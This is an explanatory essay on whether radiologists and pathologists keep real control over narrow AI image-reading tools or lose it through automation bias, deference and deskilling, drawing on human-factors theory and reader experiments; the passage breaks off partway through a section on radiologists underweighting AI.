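# Does human control over narrow AI tools erode through deference and deskilling?

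## The claim that narrow AI tools leave humans in control

A narrow AI tool is a computer system built for one bounded task. Many of the tools now in medical use analyse images. They mark suspected cancers on mammograms (X-rays of the breast), outline organs on scans before radiotherapy, or classify cells on microscope slides. Radiologists, the doctors who interpret scans, adopted them early. In a 2024 census, 69% of UK radiology departments reported using AI tools, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Regulating the use of AI in healthcare* (2026). Pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue and cells, are now adopting software for digitised slides.

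Most of this software advises and leaves the decision to a doctor. People commonly conclude that the doctor remains in control, which is plausible but may be wrong. A doctor who signs every report could still defer to the tool, which means accepting its output without an independent check. The same doctor could also lose skill after working with the tool for some time and perform worse without it than before, which is usually called deskilling.

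### Who makes the claim

Holden Karnofsky made an early general version of this claim in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), a critique of a charity that worked on the dangers of machines far more intelligent than people. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The driver then takes it or asks for another. Karnofsky called such a program a tool and contrasted it with an agent. Both compute which action would score highest on some measure, given the data. An agent then carries out the action, whereas a tool displays the result, with its likely consequences and the alternatives, for a person to use or discard. Karnofsky argued that programmers can nearly always separate computing an action from carrying it out, so they can leave out the second step, and that even a very powerful system would be much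 safer that way. He granted that a tool might misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but he saw no reason to expect it to deceive people deliberately.

Almost all of this concerns the machine. It assumes only that the user will look at the result and feel free to reject it, which is reasonable for a driver who knows the town. Readers objected at once in the comments under Karnofsky's post. One wrote that people might follow large, complicated plans without understanding them. Another, a system administrator, described routinely letting a program act with as little human input as possible once it answers a question reliably. Karnofsky had already allowed that developers might drop particular human review steps in data gathering once those steps had proved to work. The later post *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* sums up other replies, including the economic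 argument that systems which only compute and leave the acting to people will be less efficient and less valuable than systems that act.

Four years later, in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) recalled that he had once thought the tool–agent distinction might explain why so few experts worried about advanced AI, and reported that his view of the risk had changed. That change concerned advanced systems and did not affect the claim about software like Google Maps.

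The physicist Anthony Aguirre gave the idea a larger role in the 2025 essay *Keep The Future Human*, arguing for preventing the development of autonomous, general, smarter-than-human AI and building tools instead. In the chapter *Engineering the future*, Aguirre calls for "meaningful human control", which has two parts. First, people should be centrally involved in what a system does and should not delegate the key decisions to it. Aguirre thinks this is true of most current AI. Second, where a system acts on its own, its makers should guarantee limits on what it can do, estimate the probability of failure, and justify the estimate. Aguirre asks for no such estimate in the first part, but one could ask how often the person involved catches the system's mistakes, and researchers can try to measure this for medical tools.

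Medical bodies have turned the same idea into a rule. The World Medical Association's *WMA Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* (2025) calls for a "physician-in-the-loop": a licensed physician must review all AI outputs, and keep final authority over them, before they affect a patient's care. The statement also allows AI to perform some well-defined tasks independently, under human accountability, which is hard to reconcile with the requirement to review all outputs. RANZCR's *Autonomous AI Position Paper* (2024), from the college of radiologists in Australia and New Zealand, asks for a human in the loop where the AI is autonomous. In June 2026, the American Medical Association adopted policies to keep AI under physician oversight (Physicians Practice, 2026). Respondents to a UK call for evidence strongly agreed that AI should not carry full responsibility for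 clinical decisions, and the companies among them also backed human-in-the-loop safeguards, according to a summary that Patient Safety Learning carried the same month.

Clinical experts made this claim to NICE, which advises the health service in England on new technologies, when it assessed software that finds fractures on X-rays. They pointed out that UK radiation regulations require a trained person to evaluate an X-ray, so the software could not work without human interpretation and "the level of human interaction would not change". The regulations don't settle how closely that person looks at the X-ray once the software has drawn a box around a suspected fracture, which is an empirical question.

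Some people close to the technology doubt that a person's presence is enough to keep humans in control. ai@cam (2026), the University of Cambridge's AI initiative, warned in September that "human in the loop" can become a superficial form of governance in which someone is only nominally responsible. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, endorses the World Health Organization's principle that the final decision should remain with humans, but argues that pathologists who hand routine work to software may slowly become less able to check it. The wider worry that declining skills will weaken human oversight of AI across critical sectors is much less well supported. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call it highly speculative in *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of research on general-purpose AI.

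### Four conditions of control

A person has control, in the sense the claim requires, if they can notice when a tool is wrong, decide correctly without it, and act on that decision. Observers can test each of the four conditions that follow.

The person has to notice when the tool is wrong, including when it fails to mark a cancer. The known obstacle is automation bias, the tendency to follow automated output even when other available evidence contradicts it. Gitau expects this bias to be worst where the task is demanding and staff are short of time and see the software as authoritative, and finds all three conditions in laboratories that examine bone marrow.

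Noticing a problem is of little use to someone who cannot then make a good decision without the tool. The World Medical Association says that handing tasks to AI must not erode the human ability that safe care requires, or that doctors need when the system is down. It says health organisations should run refresher exercises to preserve this ability. A trainee who has worked with the tool from the start may never have developed that ability.

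The person also needs to know how the tool performs now. According to the Royal College of Radiologists, its accuracy can shift with the local population, the imaging equipment or a software update, and radiologists complain of updates that vendors do not announce. The college's *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging* compares regular checks on a tool to a car's annual roadworthiness test. A radiologist who learned two years ago that the tool's marks are nearly always right may be relying on it even though its accuracy has since changed.

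Finally, the person needs the time and the authority to overrule the tool. In the Royal College of Radiologists' *Expert clinicians must be at the forefront of AI healthcare revolution*, three UK professional bodies for imaging and radiotherapy ask regulators to treat staff numbers and protected time as requirements of patient safety. AI has not so far saved radiologists much time. In the College's figures, 56% of departments saw no effect on workload and 37% saw an increase. Authority is also uncertain, because courts have decided few cases about AI errors in health care and doctors cannot be sure who will be held responsible for one.

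All four conditions describe a person in a workplace, so researchers cannot test them by measuring only the software's accuracy. Each condition requires a different kind of study.

| Condition | Evidence that tests it | Main weakness of that evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The person notices wrong output | Experiments in which doctors read images alongside tool output that is sometimes wrong; records of how doctors worked with older detection software | Participants know that they are in an experiment, and the images usually contain far more disease or tool error than ordinary work does |
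| The person can decide well without the tool | Comparisons of doctors' unaided work before and after a period of using a tool | Patients, staffing and workload may change over the same months |
| The person knows how the tool now performs | Monitoring of tools in daily use | Someone has to establish which patients really had the disease, sometimes years later |
| The person has time and authority to overrule | Prospective trials and rollouts in working clinics; tests of safeguards | Trials mostly count diagnoses and seldom record why a doctor gave way |

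### What the doctor sees

Developers train an image-reading tool on images that experts have labelled. The tool then scores how strongly a new image, or a region of it, resembles the diseased examples. If the score is above a threshold that the manufacturer or the hospital sets, the tool marks the region or flags the whole case. Otherwise, the doctor may see no output from the tool.

When software turns a probability into a label, it hides how confident it was. Gitau describes software that sorts bone marrow cells to help diagnose multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. One requirement for the diagnosis is that abnormal plasma cells make up at least 10% of the marrow, so the count matters. Suppose the software gives a cell a 52% probability of being a plasma cell and a 48% probability of being an immature cell of another type. The screen reads "plasma cell", exactly as it would for a cell at 99%,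 so the person checking for errors can't tell from the label which cells need a closer look. Gitau would rather have the software pass doubtful cells to an expert and show its confidence, with scores accurate enough that cells marked 70% really are plasma cells about 70% of the time.

A hypothetical round of breast screening shows how the usual measures of performance are related. Of 10,000 women, 100 have cancer and 9,900 do not. The radiologists call back 80 of the women with cancer and, mistakenly, 297 of those without it.

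- Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that they correctly call positive: 80 of 100, or 80%.
- Specificity is the share of healthy cases that they correctly call negative: 9,603 of 9,900, or 97%.
- The recall rate is the share of all screened women whom they call back for further tests: 377 of 10,000, or about 3.8%.

Twenty women with cancer were given the all-clear. If 15 of them are diagnosed before their next screen is due, those 15 cases are interval cancers. In a real programme, nobody knows on the day of the screen that 100 of the women have cancer. Interval cancers are one of the few ways to learn what the readers missed, though the count also includes tumours that grew after the screen. Plain accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is nearly useless here, because a program that cleared every woman would be 99% accurate and find no cancer. Lowering a tool's threshold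 raises its sensitivity and reduces its specificity, so neither figure means much without the other.

### Four ways of using a tool

In a second read, the doctor forms a judgement before looking at the tool's output, so the tool can't influence that initial judgement and any disagreement is easy to see. This takes extra time. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Integrating image analysis AI with radiology reporting workflows*, a consultation draft, treats reporting before the AI analysis as rare.

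In a concurrent read, the doctor sees the tool's marks on the image while still forming a judgement. This is quicker, but it leaves no separate human opinion to compare with the tool's, so an observer cannot easily tell whether the doctor agreed with the tool or deferred to it.

Hospitals also use tools to sort cases by risk. In the mildest form, the score changes only the order of the worklist, so a radiologist sees suspicious scans sooner but still sees them all. A screening programme can go further and assign one reader instead of two to low-scoring cases. A person still makes every decision, which is consistent with the claim, but the software determines how much human attention each patient gets, and patients whose cancers receive low scores get the least.

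The last option is to let the software issue the result for some or all cases without a human reader. In January 2026, the Royal College of Radiologists described autonomous AI as neither permissible nor well-evidenced at present, but noted that large UK trials were exploring it. The claim that narrow tools leave humans in control does not apply to cases that no human reads. Any control people keep over these cases belongs to whoever sets the threshold and audits the results.

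Findings about software working alone do not automatically apply to professionals using it. When a patient charity told NICE that fracture software produces many false positives, NICE replied in its *Consultation comments and responses* that this finding concerned software working alone, while its own assessment compared professionals with and without the software's help.

### Accuracy and control can move apart

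In the earlier example of 100 women with cancer, radiologists working alone find 80 of the cancers. Suppose a tool marks 90, and the radiologists would have found 6 of the 10 it misses. If they defer to it completely, they find 90, which is ten more than before and a gain for patients. If they keep looking for themselves and call a woman back whenever they suspect a cancer or the tool marks one, they find 96, but they also raise more false alarms.

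Deference is therefore not foolish in itself. A radiologist who overrules a better tool out of habit or pride keeps control but serves patients worse. But complete deference removes the check on the tool's errors, and the six cancers are the immediate harm. The harm could be larger if the tool gets worse. If the hospital buys a new scanner and the tool's sensitivity drops to 60%, radiologists who defer will find 60 cancers, while those who kept reading for themselves and kept the skill to do it will still find at least 80. A trial that ended the month before the scanner arrived would have shown the deferring radiologists finding ten more cancers than they would have found unaided.

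## Why people may stop checking a reliable tool

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, took up this problem decades before hospitals bought image-reading software. Most of their evidence comes from aircraft and industrial plants.

Much of the later theory goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Bainbridge, a psychologist, observed that designers may automate a process because they regard its operator as unreliable, yet leave the operator whatever tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator's remaining job is usually to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Automation makes both tasks harder, since the operator has little to watch and no longer practises the work. Some thirty years later, a review titled *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* found that technology had become faster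 and more reliable but the ironies remained.

### Rare errors weaken vigilance

Bainbridge cited laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a nearly eventless display for more than about half an hour. An industrial plant therefore needs an automatic alarm for unlikely faults. But then someone has to notice when the alarm fails, and an operator who has seen it work for years is unlikely to be looking. Bainbridge doubted the obvious remedies would work. Operators who must keep a log can write down numbers without noticing what they are, and if managers made the system fail more often to keep people alert, the operators would stop trusting it.

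A radiologist reading mammograms is never idle in this way, but cancers that the tool misses are just as rare. Fewer than 1% of women in a screening programme have cancer. If the tool misses one cancer in ten, at most about one case in a thousand contains a cancer it failed to mark, so a radiologist who reads 5,000 cases a year encounters perhaps five such cases.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, tested whether people watch less closely when they have an automated aid. They distinguished omission errors from commission errors. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the aid did not point it out. In a commission error, a person follows the aid's wrong advice without checking other information, or even though other information contradicts it. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details of what appears to be the same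 experiment. Eighty students flew eight short flights on a desktop simulator. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a point on the map. Half of them also had an aid that told them when to press. The experimenters told this group that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map never were.

Of 100 events, the aid gave no prompt for six and a wrong instruction for another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unprompted events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen.

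In the 1999 paper, students with the aid did better across all 100 events, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68 for students without it. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events where the aid was right, and about 6 fewer on the 12 where it was wrong. If each group had kept responding as it did, the aid would have stopped raising the number of correct responses once it was wrong about 20 times in 100. The paper's abstract nevertheless reports that people without the aid outperformed those who had it, and Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated that result as a reason for alarm about modern cockpits.

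The participants were students with ten minutes' practice, so the effect may differ in size among professionals, but it probably still occurs. The same researchers had earlier found both kinds of error in pilots on a simulated flight, as Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) recount in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*

In another of Skitka's experiments, 48 pairs of students made about as many errors as 48 students working alone. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction made no difference. Explaining the two kinds of error beforehand reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but had no significant effect on omission errors.

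### Checking costs time and attention

In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey attributed complacency and automation bias largely to attention. People monitor a machine less closely when other tasks compete for their attention, and they shift attention away from the machine that seems to need the least monitoring. Parasuraman and Manzey found this in experts as well as novices, and concluded that practice alone does not prevent it.

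Competing tasks may not fully explain automation bias. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, note that it also occurs in people with only one task, which suggests that the difficulty of verifying the output matters. People who were short of time relied on automation more in some experiments and less in others.

Checking a tool that reads medical images takes more work when the tool marks nothing. A radiologist can check a mark by looking at one region, but to confirm that the tool missed nothing, they have to search the whole image, which is the work the tool was supposed to make easier. Omission errors are therefore likely to be harder to prevent than commission errors.

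Bainbridge thought that there were some checks no operator could do. A computer can take more factors into account than a person can, and faster, so the person can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge argued that if the plant installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, the person monitoring it has "an impossible task". Radiologists are better placed because they can see the same image as the tool and are trained to read it unaided, but the objection applies more to them as tools begin to find things they cannot see.

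Alberdi and colleagues dislike the word "complacency" because it blames the user and covers only one of several causes of the same mistake. A tool that marks many harmless spots leaves the reader less time to search the rest of the image, because the reader has to dismiss each mark. The reader can then miss a cancer without trusting the tool at all. A reader who sees a doubtful shadow may also wait for the tool's marks before deciding to recall the woman, and send her home if no mark appears. This reader has searched properly and broken no rule, but now needs stronger evidence before acting. In their own research on mammography, Alberdi and colleagues found harmful effects even where readers said that they mistrusted the software.

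### Advice anchors judgement

Anchoring is the tendency of an initial piece of information, even an irrelevant one, to pull later judgements towards it. Researchers often measure the pull of advice with a ratio that they call the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final judgement − initial judgement) ÷ (advice − initial judgement)

Suppose a pathologist estimates that 40% of the cells in a tissue image are tumour cells, sees that the software's estimate is 60%, and settles on 50%. The weight given to the software's estimate is the 10-point shift divided by the 20-point gap, or 0.5. It would be 0 if the pathologist had ignored the software and 1 if they had adopted its figure.

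According to the research that Rosbach and colleagues review, giving advice a weight of about 0.5 is generally rational when the advice is well meant and independent of one's own estimate. People usually give it only about 0.3. General practitioners who assessed cancer risk with AI gave its advice a weight of about 0.54, close to the rational benchmark, and an even higher weight would have been justified if the software was better than they were. A high weight therefore doesn't show bias by itself. Evidence of harmful anchoring has to come from cases where the advice is wrong and the doctor was right before seeing it, or would have been right without it.

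Researchers also need a person's initial judgement to calculate the ratio. They have one for a second read, where the person judges the case before seeing the tool's output, but not for a concurrent read, where the person sees the output from the start. Anchoring could be strong in a concurrent read, and the records would not show it.

### Unpractised skills fade

An experienced operator adjusting a plant by hand brings the output smoothly to its new level with few corrections, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct repeatedly. Bainbridge argued that an expert who has spent years monitoring may have become inexperienced, and will have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong and the job requires more skill than normal. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result.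 Bainbridge reported a concern that the first automated plants depended on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations could not be expected to have those skills.

Bainbridge argued from general facts about memory and skill. She did not follow a group of operators from before automation to after it, as a direct test would require. The comparison with medicine is also imperfect. A radiologist who reads with a tool still decides many times a day whether marked spots are suspicious, and so keeps practising that skill, but does not practise searching an unmarked image. If skill does fade, the ability to search should therefore fade more than the ability to judge marked spots.

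Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short time in every shift, or practise on a simulator where that is impossible. The most successful systems, which rarely need intervention, might then need the greatest investment in training.

### The case for deferring

Much of this behaviour may be sensible. In one form of it, which Alberdi and colleagues call "normative reliance", readers learn from experience that the absence of a mark usually means there is no cancer, so they search unmarked cases less. In the earlier example of 10,000 women, 100 of them with cancer, suppose that a tool marks 90 of the cancers and mistakenly marks 990 healthy women. One in 12 of the marked women has cancer, compared with one in 892 of the 8,920 unmarked women. A radiologist with limited time should spend more of it on the marked cases, because giving every image equal attention would probably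 mean finding fewer cancers.

Skitka's students had less reason to defer to their aid than radiologists do, because they knew their gauges were always right. They also underestimated the aid, believing on average that it caught about 81% of events when it actually caught 94%. Radiologists' only alternative to the tool's opinion is their own fallible judgment, so deferring to a better tool can be their most accurate option.

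People may spend the time that automation frees on harder cases, as its supporters argue, but this does not happen by itself. The students with the aid steered no better than the others and found the work just as difficult. Most UK radiology departments using AI have reported no reduction in workload. Bainbridge thought that removing the easy parts of a job could make the difficult parts harder, because the person then knows less about what has been going on. That is a serious problem in a control room, where the state of the plant develops over hours, and probably a smaller one in radiology, where each patient is a new case.

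The argument for deferring has a weakness, because it depends on knowing how good the tool is. The radiologist in the example needs to know that one unmarked case in 892 contains a cancer, and to learn promptly if that rises to one in 200. Radiologists who defer are poorly placed to find out, because they have stopped looking at the unmarked cases.

### When the pair does worse than the reader alone

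Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, set out a formula for how a reader and a tool fail together. Written in terms of cancers found, it is:

S = a × h1 + (1 − a) × h0

Here S is the sensitivity of the pair, and a is the sensitivity of the tool. The reader detects a share h1 of the cancers the tool flags and a share h0 of those it misses. The formula covers only missed cancers, so false alarms need a separate calculation.

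Suppose, for illustration, that a reader working alone finds 75% of cancers, whether or not the tool would have flagged them. With the tool, the reader finds 95% of the flagged cancers (h1 = 0.95) but only 40% of the others (h0 = 0.40). If the tool flags 90% of cancers, the reader finds 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.895, or 89.5%, a large improvement on 75%. If the tool's sensitivity falls to 60% and the reader's habits stay the same, the reader finds 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.73, or 73%, which is less than the reader would find without the tool.

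To find the break-even point, set S equal to the unaided rate u and solve for a:

a = (u − h0) ÷ (h1 − h0) = (0.75 − 0.40) ÷ (0.95 − 0.40) ≈ 0.64

Below a sensitivity of about 64%, the tool does net harm. The result depends heavily on h0, as the same calculation shows for readers who differ only in how well they search unflagged images:

| Share of unflagged cancers the reader finds (h0) | Pair's sensitivity if the tool flags 90% | Pair's sensitivity if the tool flags 60% | Break-even sensitivity of the tool |
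|---|---|---|---|
| 75% (no deference) | 93.0% | 87.0% | None: the pair always does better |
| 60% | 91.5% | 81.0% | 43% |
| 40% | 89.5% | 73.0% | 64% |
| 20% | 87.5% | 65.0% | 73% |

While the tool works well, the most and least vigilant readers in the table are only 5.5 percentage points apart, a gap a trial could easily miss. When the tool gets worse, the gap grows to 22 points.

A reader working alone may find fewer than the assumed 75% of the cancers that software misses, because those cancers may also be harder for people to detect. In *Computer Aided Detection*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues re-analysed a British experiment and found that the software had missed most of the cancers that readers missed without it. If an unaided reader finds 79% of the flagged cancers and 40% of the rest, the overall rate is still 75%, but an h0 of 0.40 would then show no deference. A low h0 is evidence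 of deference only if readers find more of the same cancers without the tool.

How much a better tool helps also depends on which cases it improves on. In an invented example by Strigini and colleagues, a tenth of cancers are difficult and the rest are easy. Cutting the tool's misses on easy cancers by 90% barely changes the share of cancers that the reader and tool together miss, from 18.9% to 18.7%, because readers find most of the easy ones anyway. The same improvement on difficult cancers lowers the share to 17.1%.

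The sharp fall in the worked example also assumes that h1 and h0 stay the same when the tool changes. Strigini and colleagues warn that they may change, because readers could relax as a tool improves or grow more careful if they notice it failing. But the tool's misses are so rare in screening that readers may never see enough of them to adjust. Researchers would need to measure whether real tools lose this much sensitivity and what h0 is for real readers.

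### What each mechanism predicts

When the software is down, someone who has only been deferring to it can go back to searching the whole image, but someone who has lost the skill cannot. An experiment that lasts an afternoon can detect deference, while detecting deskilling takes months.

| Explanation | What researchers should find if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Rare errors weaken vigilance | Readers miss more unflagged cancers as the tool's errors become rarer, and more late in a session | Readers catch rare errors as often as common ones |
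| Checking costs time | Omission errors rise with workload and with the number of false marks, and fall when output is easy to verify | Readers with ample time miss just as many |
| Advice anchors judgement | Wrong output pulls judgements towards it even when there is time to check, and more so if readers see it before deciding | Readers abandon correct judgements no more often after wrong advice than when they simply read the case again |
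| Unpractised skills fade | Doctors do worse without the tool after months of using it than they did before they had it | Unaided performance holds steady |
| Deference is rational | Readers rely on the tool most where it is most accurate, and less once they learn that it has become worse | Reliance stays the same whatever readers learn about accuracy |

Theorists also disagree about who is most at risk. One theory that Rosbach and colleagues discuss predicts that people with little experience will rely on a tool most, and less experienced physicians have changed their diagnoses more readily when software disagreed with them. But in a study of spelling and grammar checkers, the errors the software failed to flag harmed the work of skilled writers more than that of weaker ones, perhaps because the skilled writers would have caught more of those errors on their own.

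## Reading experiments with radiologists

In a reading experiment, radiologists interpret a fixed set of images for which the researchers already know the answers, and the researchers control what tool output the radiologists see. The cases a tool gets wrong may be hard for everyone, so the better experiments have the same radiologists read the same images with and without the tool. If they do worse when they see the tool's wrong output, that output is the likely cause.

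### Wrong suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports one of the first experiments on how radiologists respond to wrong AI advice about mammograms. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to give each of 50 mammograms a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale that runs from normal to highly suggestive of cancer and helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists saw a suggested category for each mammogram and believed it came from a new AI system, but the researchers had simulated the system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

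| Radiologists | Number | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Given 12 wrong AI suggestions, the average inexperienced radiologist still chose the right category two or three times, and the average very experienced one five or six times. The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years' experience, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. Inexperienced readers were also the least confident in their own ratings, according to AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI*. Their lack of confidence may partly explain why they followed the wrong suggestions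 so often.

These effects are large but easy to misread. The radiologists never rated the mammograms without suggestions, so the gap of about 60 percentage points in the first row combines the harm from wrong suggestions with any help from correct ones. The measure also counts every wrong category as an error, so calling a harmless finding "probably benign" instead of "benign" counts as an error, though it is much less serious than clearing a woman with a tumour.

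A later experiment on X-rays found much less harm. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's feedback and could then revise it. Wrong feedback lowered their accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 points among students, while correct feedback raised it by about 13 points in both cases. Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's, as in a second read, may have protected them. But the task and the participants also differed from those in the earlier experiment, so we can't attribute all of the reduction in harm to the order.

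### The same advice from a person

Two years before Dratsch's experiment, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues tested whether doctors respond differently to advice when they think it comes from an AI (*Do as AI say*, 2021). They recruited 138 radiologists and 127 doctors from internal and emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each doctor diagnosed eight cases using written advice, which was wrong in two of them. Human experts prepared all the advice, but some doctors were told it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

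The label made no significant difference to accuracy. Wrong advice did similar harm under either label, and radiologists performed about 40% better when the advice was accurate. They rated advice labelled as AI lower in quality but followed it anyway, much as Alberdi and colleagues had found with readers who mistrusted their mammography software. Asking radiologists whether they trust a tool is therefore a poor way to find out whether they defer to it.

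This result weakens the idea that people are especially prone to defer to machines. A colleague's mistaken opinion can mislead a radiologist too. But Gaube and colleagues point out that doctors usually ask a colleague after reviewing the case themselves, and the two can then discuss it. A tool can show its advice on every case before the doctor has formed an opinion, and if it makes a systematic error, every doctor who uses it receives the same bad advice.

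### Cancers the tool does not mark

The most direct evidence on omission errors comes from *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), a University of Nottingham study of ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, the same 60 with a commercial tool made by Lunit. The tool marked any region it gave a suspicion score of at least 10 out of 100.

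The researchers had chosen the cases so that the tool would often be wrong. It missed 14 of the 40 cancers and wrongly marked 14 of the 20 mammograms without cancer. Pathology results or three years of follow-up had established which women had cancer.

The tool missed 14 cancers. The median reader found about ten of them without the tool (71% sensitivity) and five or six with it (39%). So the formula's h0, the share of unflagged cancers that readers find, was low even for cancers that the same readers could find unaided, which is evidence of deference.

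False alarms had the opposite result. On the 14 healthy mammograms that the tool wrongly marked, median specificity rose from 21% to 39%, so the typical reader cleared three of them alone and five or six with the tool. Readers often dismissed the tool's false marks, but they still recalled more than half of these women. The mammograms evidently looked suspicious to people too, since readers had recalled even more of the women before the tool gave any advice.

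### Why false alarms did less harm

This is probably partly because a mark is quicker to check than an unmarked image. An experienced reader can look at the marked region, see a harmless overlap of tissue and move on.

The tool's marks may also have reassured readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reproduces one of the healthy cases, in which the tool marked three regions with suspicion scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers had wrongly marked something for recall without the tool, but only two did so with it. A reader who takes a score of 35% to mean "probably harmless" is deferring to the tool, here with a good result. Some of the reduction in false alarms may therefore also come from deference.

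Readers may instead have become generally less willing to recall women when AI was present, which would raise specificity and lower sensitivity. The same pattern appeared in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, a Swedish experiment with an unusually high share of cancers, where AI support lowered sensitivity by 7%, raised specificity by 28% and cut reading time by 38%. General reluctance would also make readers miss some cancers that the tool marks correctly, whereas deference would help them find more of those cancers.

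Experience seems to matter particularly for false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are weak bulges in the brain's arteries. On some of the scans, the AI had marked a harmless variation. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings of these scans as normal without AI, but only seven of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers the count fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. The Nottingham readers were also very experienced, yet they missed the unmarked cancers. Knowing what a harmless variation looks like helps a reader reject a bad mark, but it doesn't prompt the reader to search where there is no mark.

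The contrast between the two kinds of error does not appear in every study. *The message matters* summarises earlier laboratory work which also found that people miss more cancers when software fails to highlight them than when they have no software. In that work, however, wrong marks led people to raise more false alarms.

Taib and colleagues concluded that manufacturers should first reduce missed cancers, because readers may dismiss false marks, but should do so without adding marks. This is hard to do because the threshold was already 10 out of 100, so the tool had given the missed cancers very low scores, and lowering it further would mark many more healthy regions. Marks also take time to dismiss. Median reading time rose from 25 seconds for cases with no marks to 34 seconds for cases with four or more.

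### Where readers look

The Nottingham team also tracked readers' fixations, the moments when the eye rests on one spot. On cancers that the tool missed, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with the tool and 0.47 without it. On the tool's false alarms, fixations lasted 0.54 seconds with the tool and 0.56 without it. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes Taib and colleagues, who interpret the lower fixation rate as reduced search effort and the shorter fixations as a quicker, more superficial look at false marks.

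Both changes are in the direction that theories of attention predict, but they are tiny. Over a 25-second reading, the first amounts to a drop of less than one fixation. This alone is unlikely to have made the median reader miss four or five of 14 cancers. Some readers may have looked at the tumour and let it pass because the tool had not marked it, like the reader in Alberdi's account who waits for a mark before recalling the woman. These averages do not show whether readers never looked at a missed cancer or saw it and dismissed it.

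The team found changes in gaze only where the tool was wrong. It would be odd if gaze changed only there, because readers do not know when the tool has missed something. An unmarked mammogram with a hidden cancer can look just like an unmarked mammogram of a healthy woman, so readers who search one less carefully should do the same with the other. The test set contained only six mammograms of healthy women that the tool had correctly left unmarked, too few to rule out the same change in those.

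A year earlier, Jessie Gommers and colleagues published a more encouraging eye-tracking experiment, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025). Twelve radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer, with and without AI. According to RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), their accuracy was higher with AI, meaning that their suspicion better separated women with cancer from women without it. The researchers found no clear difference in average sensitivity, specificity or reading time, so the evidence that radiologists made better recall decisions is weaker than the article's headline suggests.

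With AI, these radiologists spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast. Gommers and colleagues call this a more efficient search, which is true as long as the cancer lies in an area the tool has marked. When the tool misses a cancer, the tumour is in the part of the breast that the radiologists now spend less time examining. The two experiments therefore conflict less than they seem to. In both, readers let the tool guide their attention, but the Nottingham team had selected its cancer cases so that the tool missed the cancer in more than a third of them.

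Both results could hold in the same clinic, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a tool misses ten of 100 cancers. If readers' sensitivity on those ten falls from 71% to 39%, they lose about three cancers. Finding four more of the other 90 would leave patients better off overall. Gommers similarly argues that the risk from erroneous AI is fairly low because AI has matched radiologists in several studies, but also warns against overreliance.

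Radiologists also change their answers for reasons other than deference. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists gave their reasons for revising mammogram ratings after seeing AI output. Sometimes the AI had pointed out a finding they had overlooked, and about as often they had trusted it more than their first judgement. When they changed only their confidence, trust in the AI was the main reason. A tool can thus make a trainee more confident in an answer without giving them any new reason to believe it, and the final report won't show the change.

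### Radiologists who give AI too little weight

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists' accuracy did not approach that of the AI assisting them, which it should if they usually deferred to it. In their experiment, 227 professional radiologists judged chest X-rays from 324 past patients, with or without the AI's estimate of the probability of each condition, and with or without the patient's clinical history. Five specialists' judgments served as the correct answers, since many chest conditions have no definitive test.

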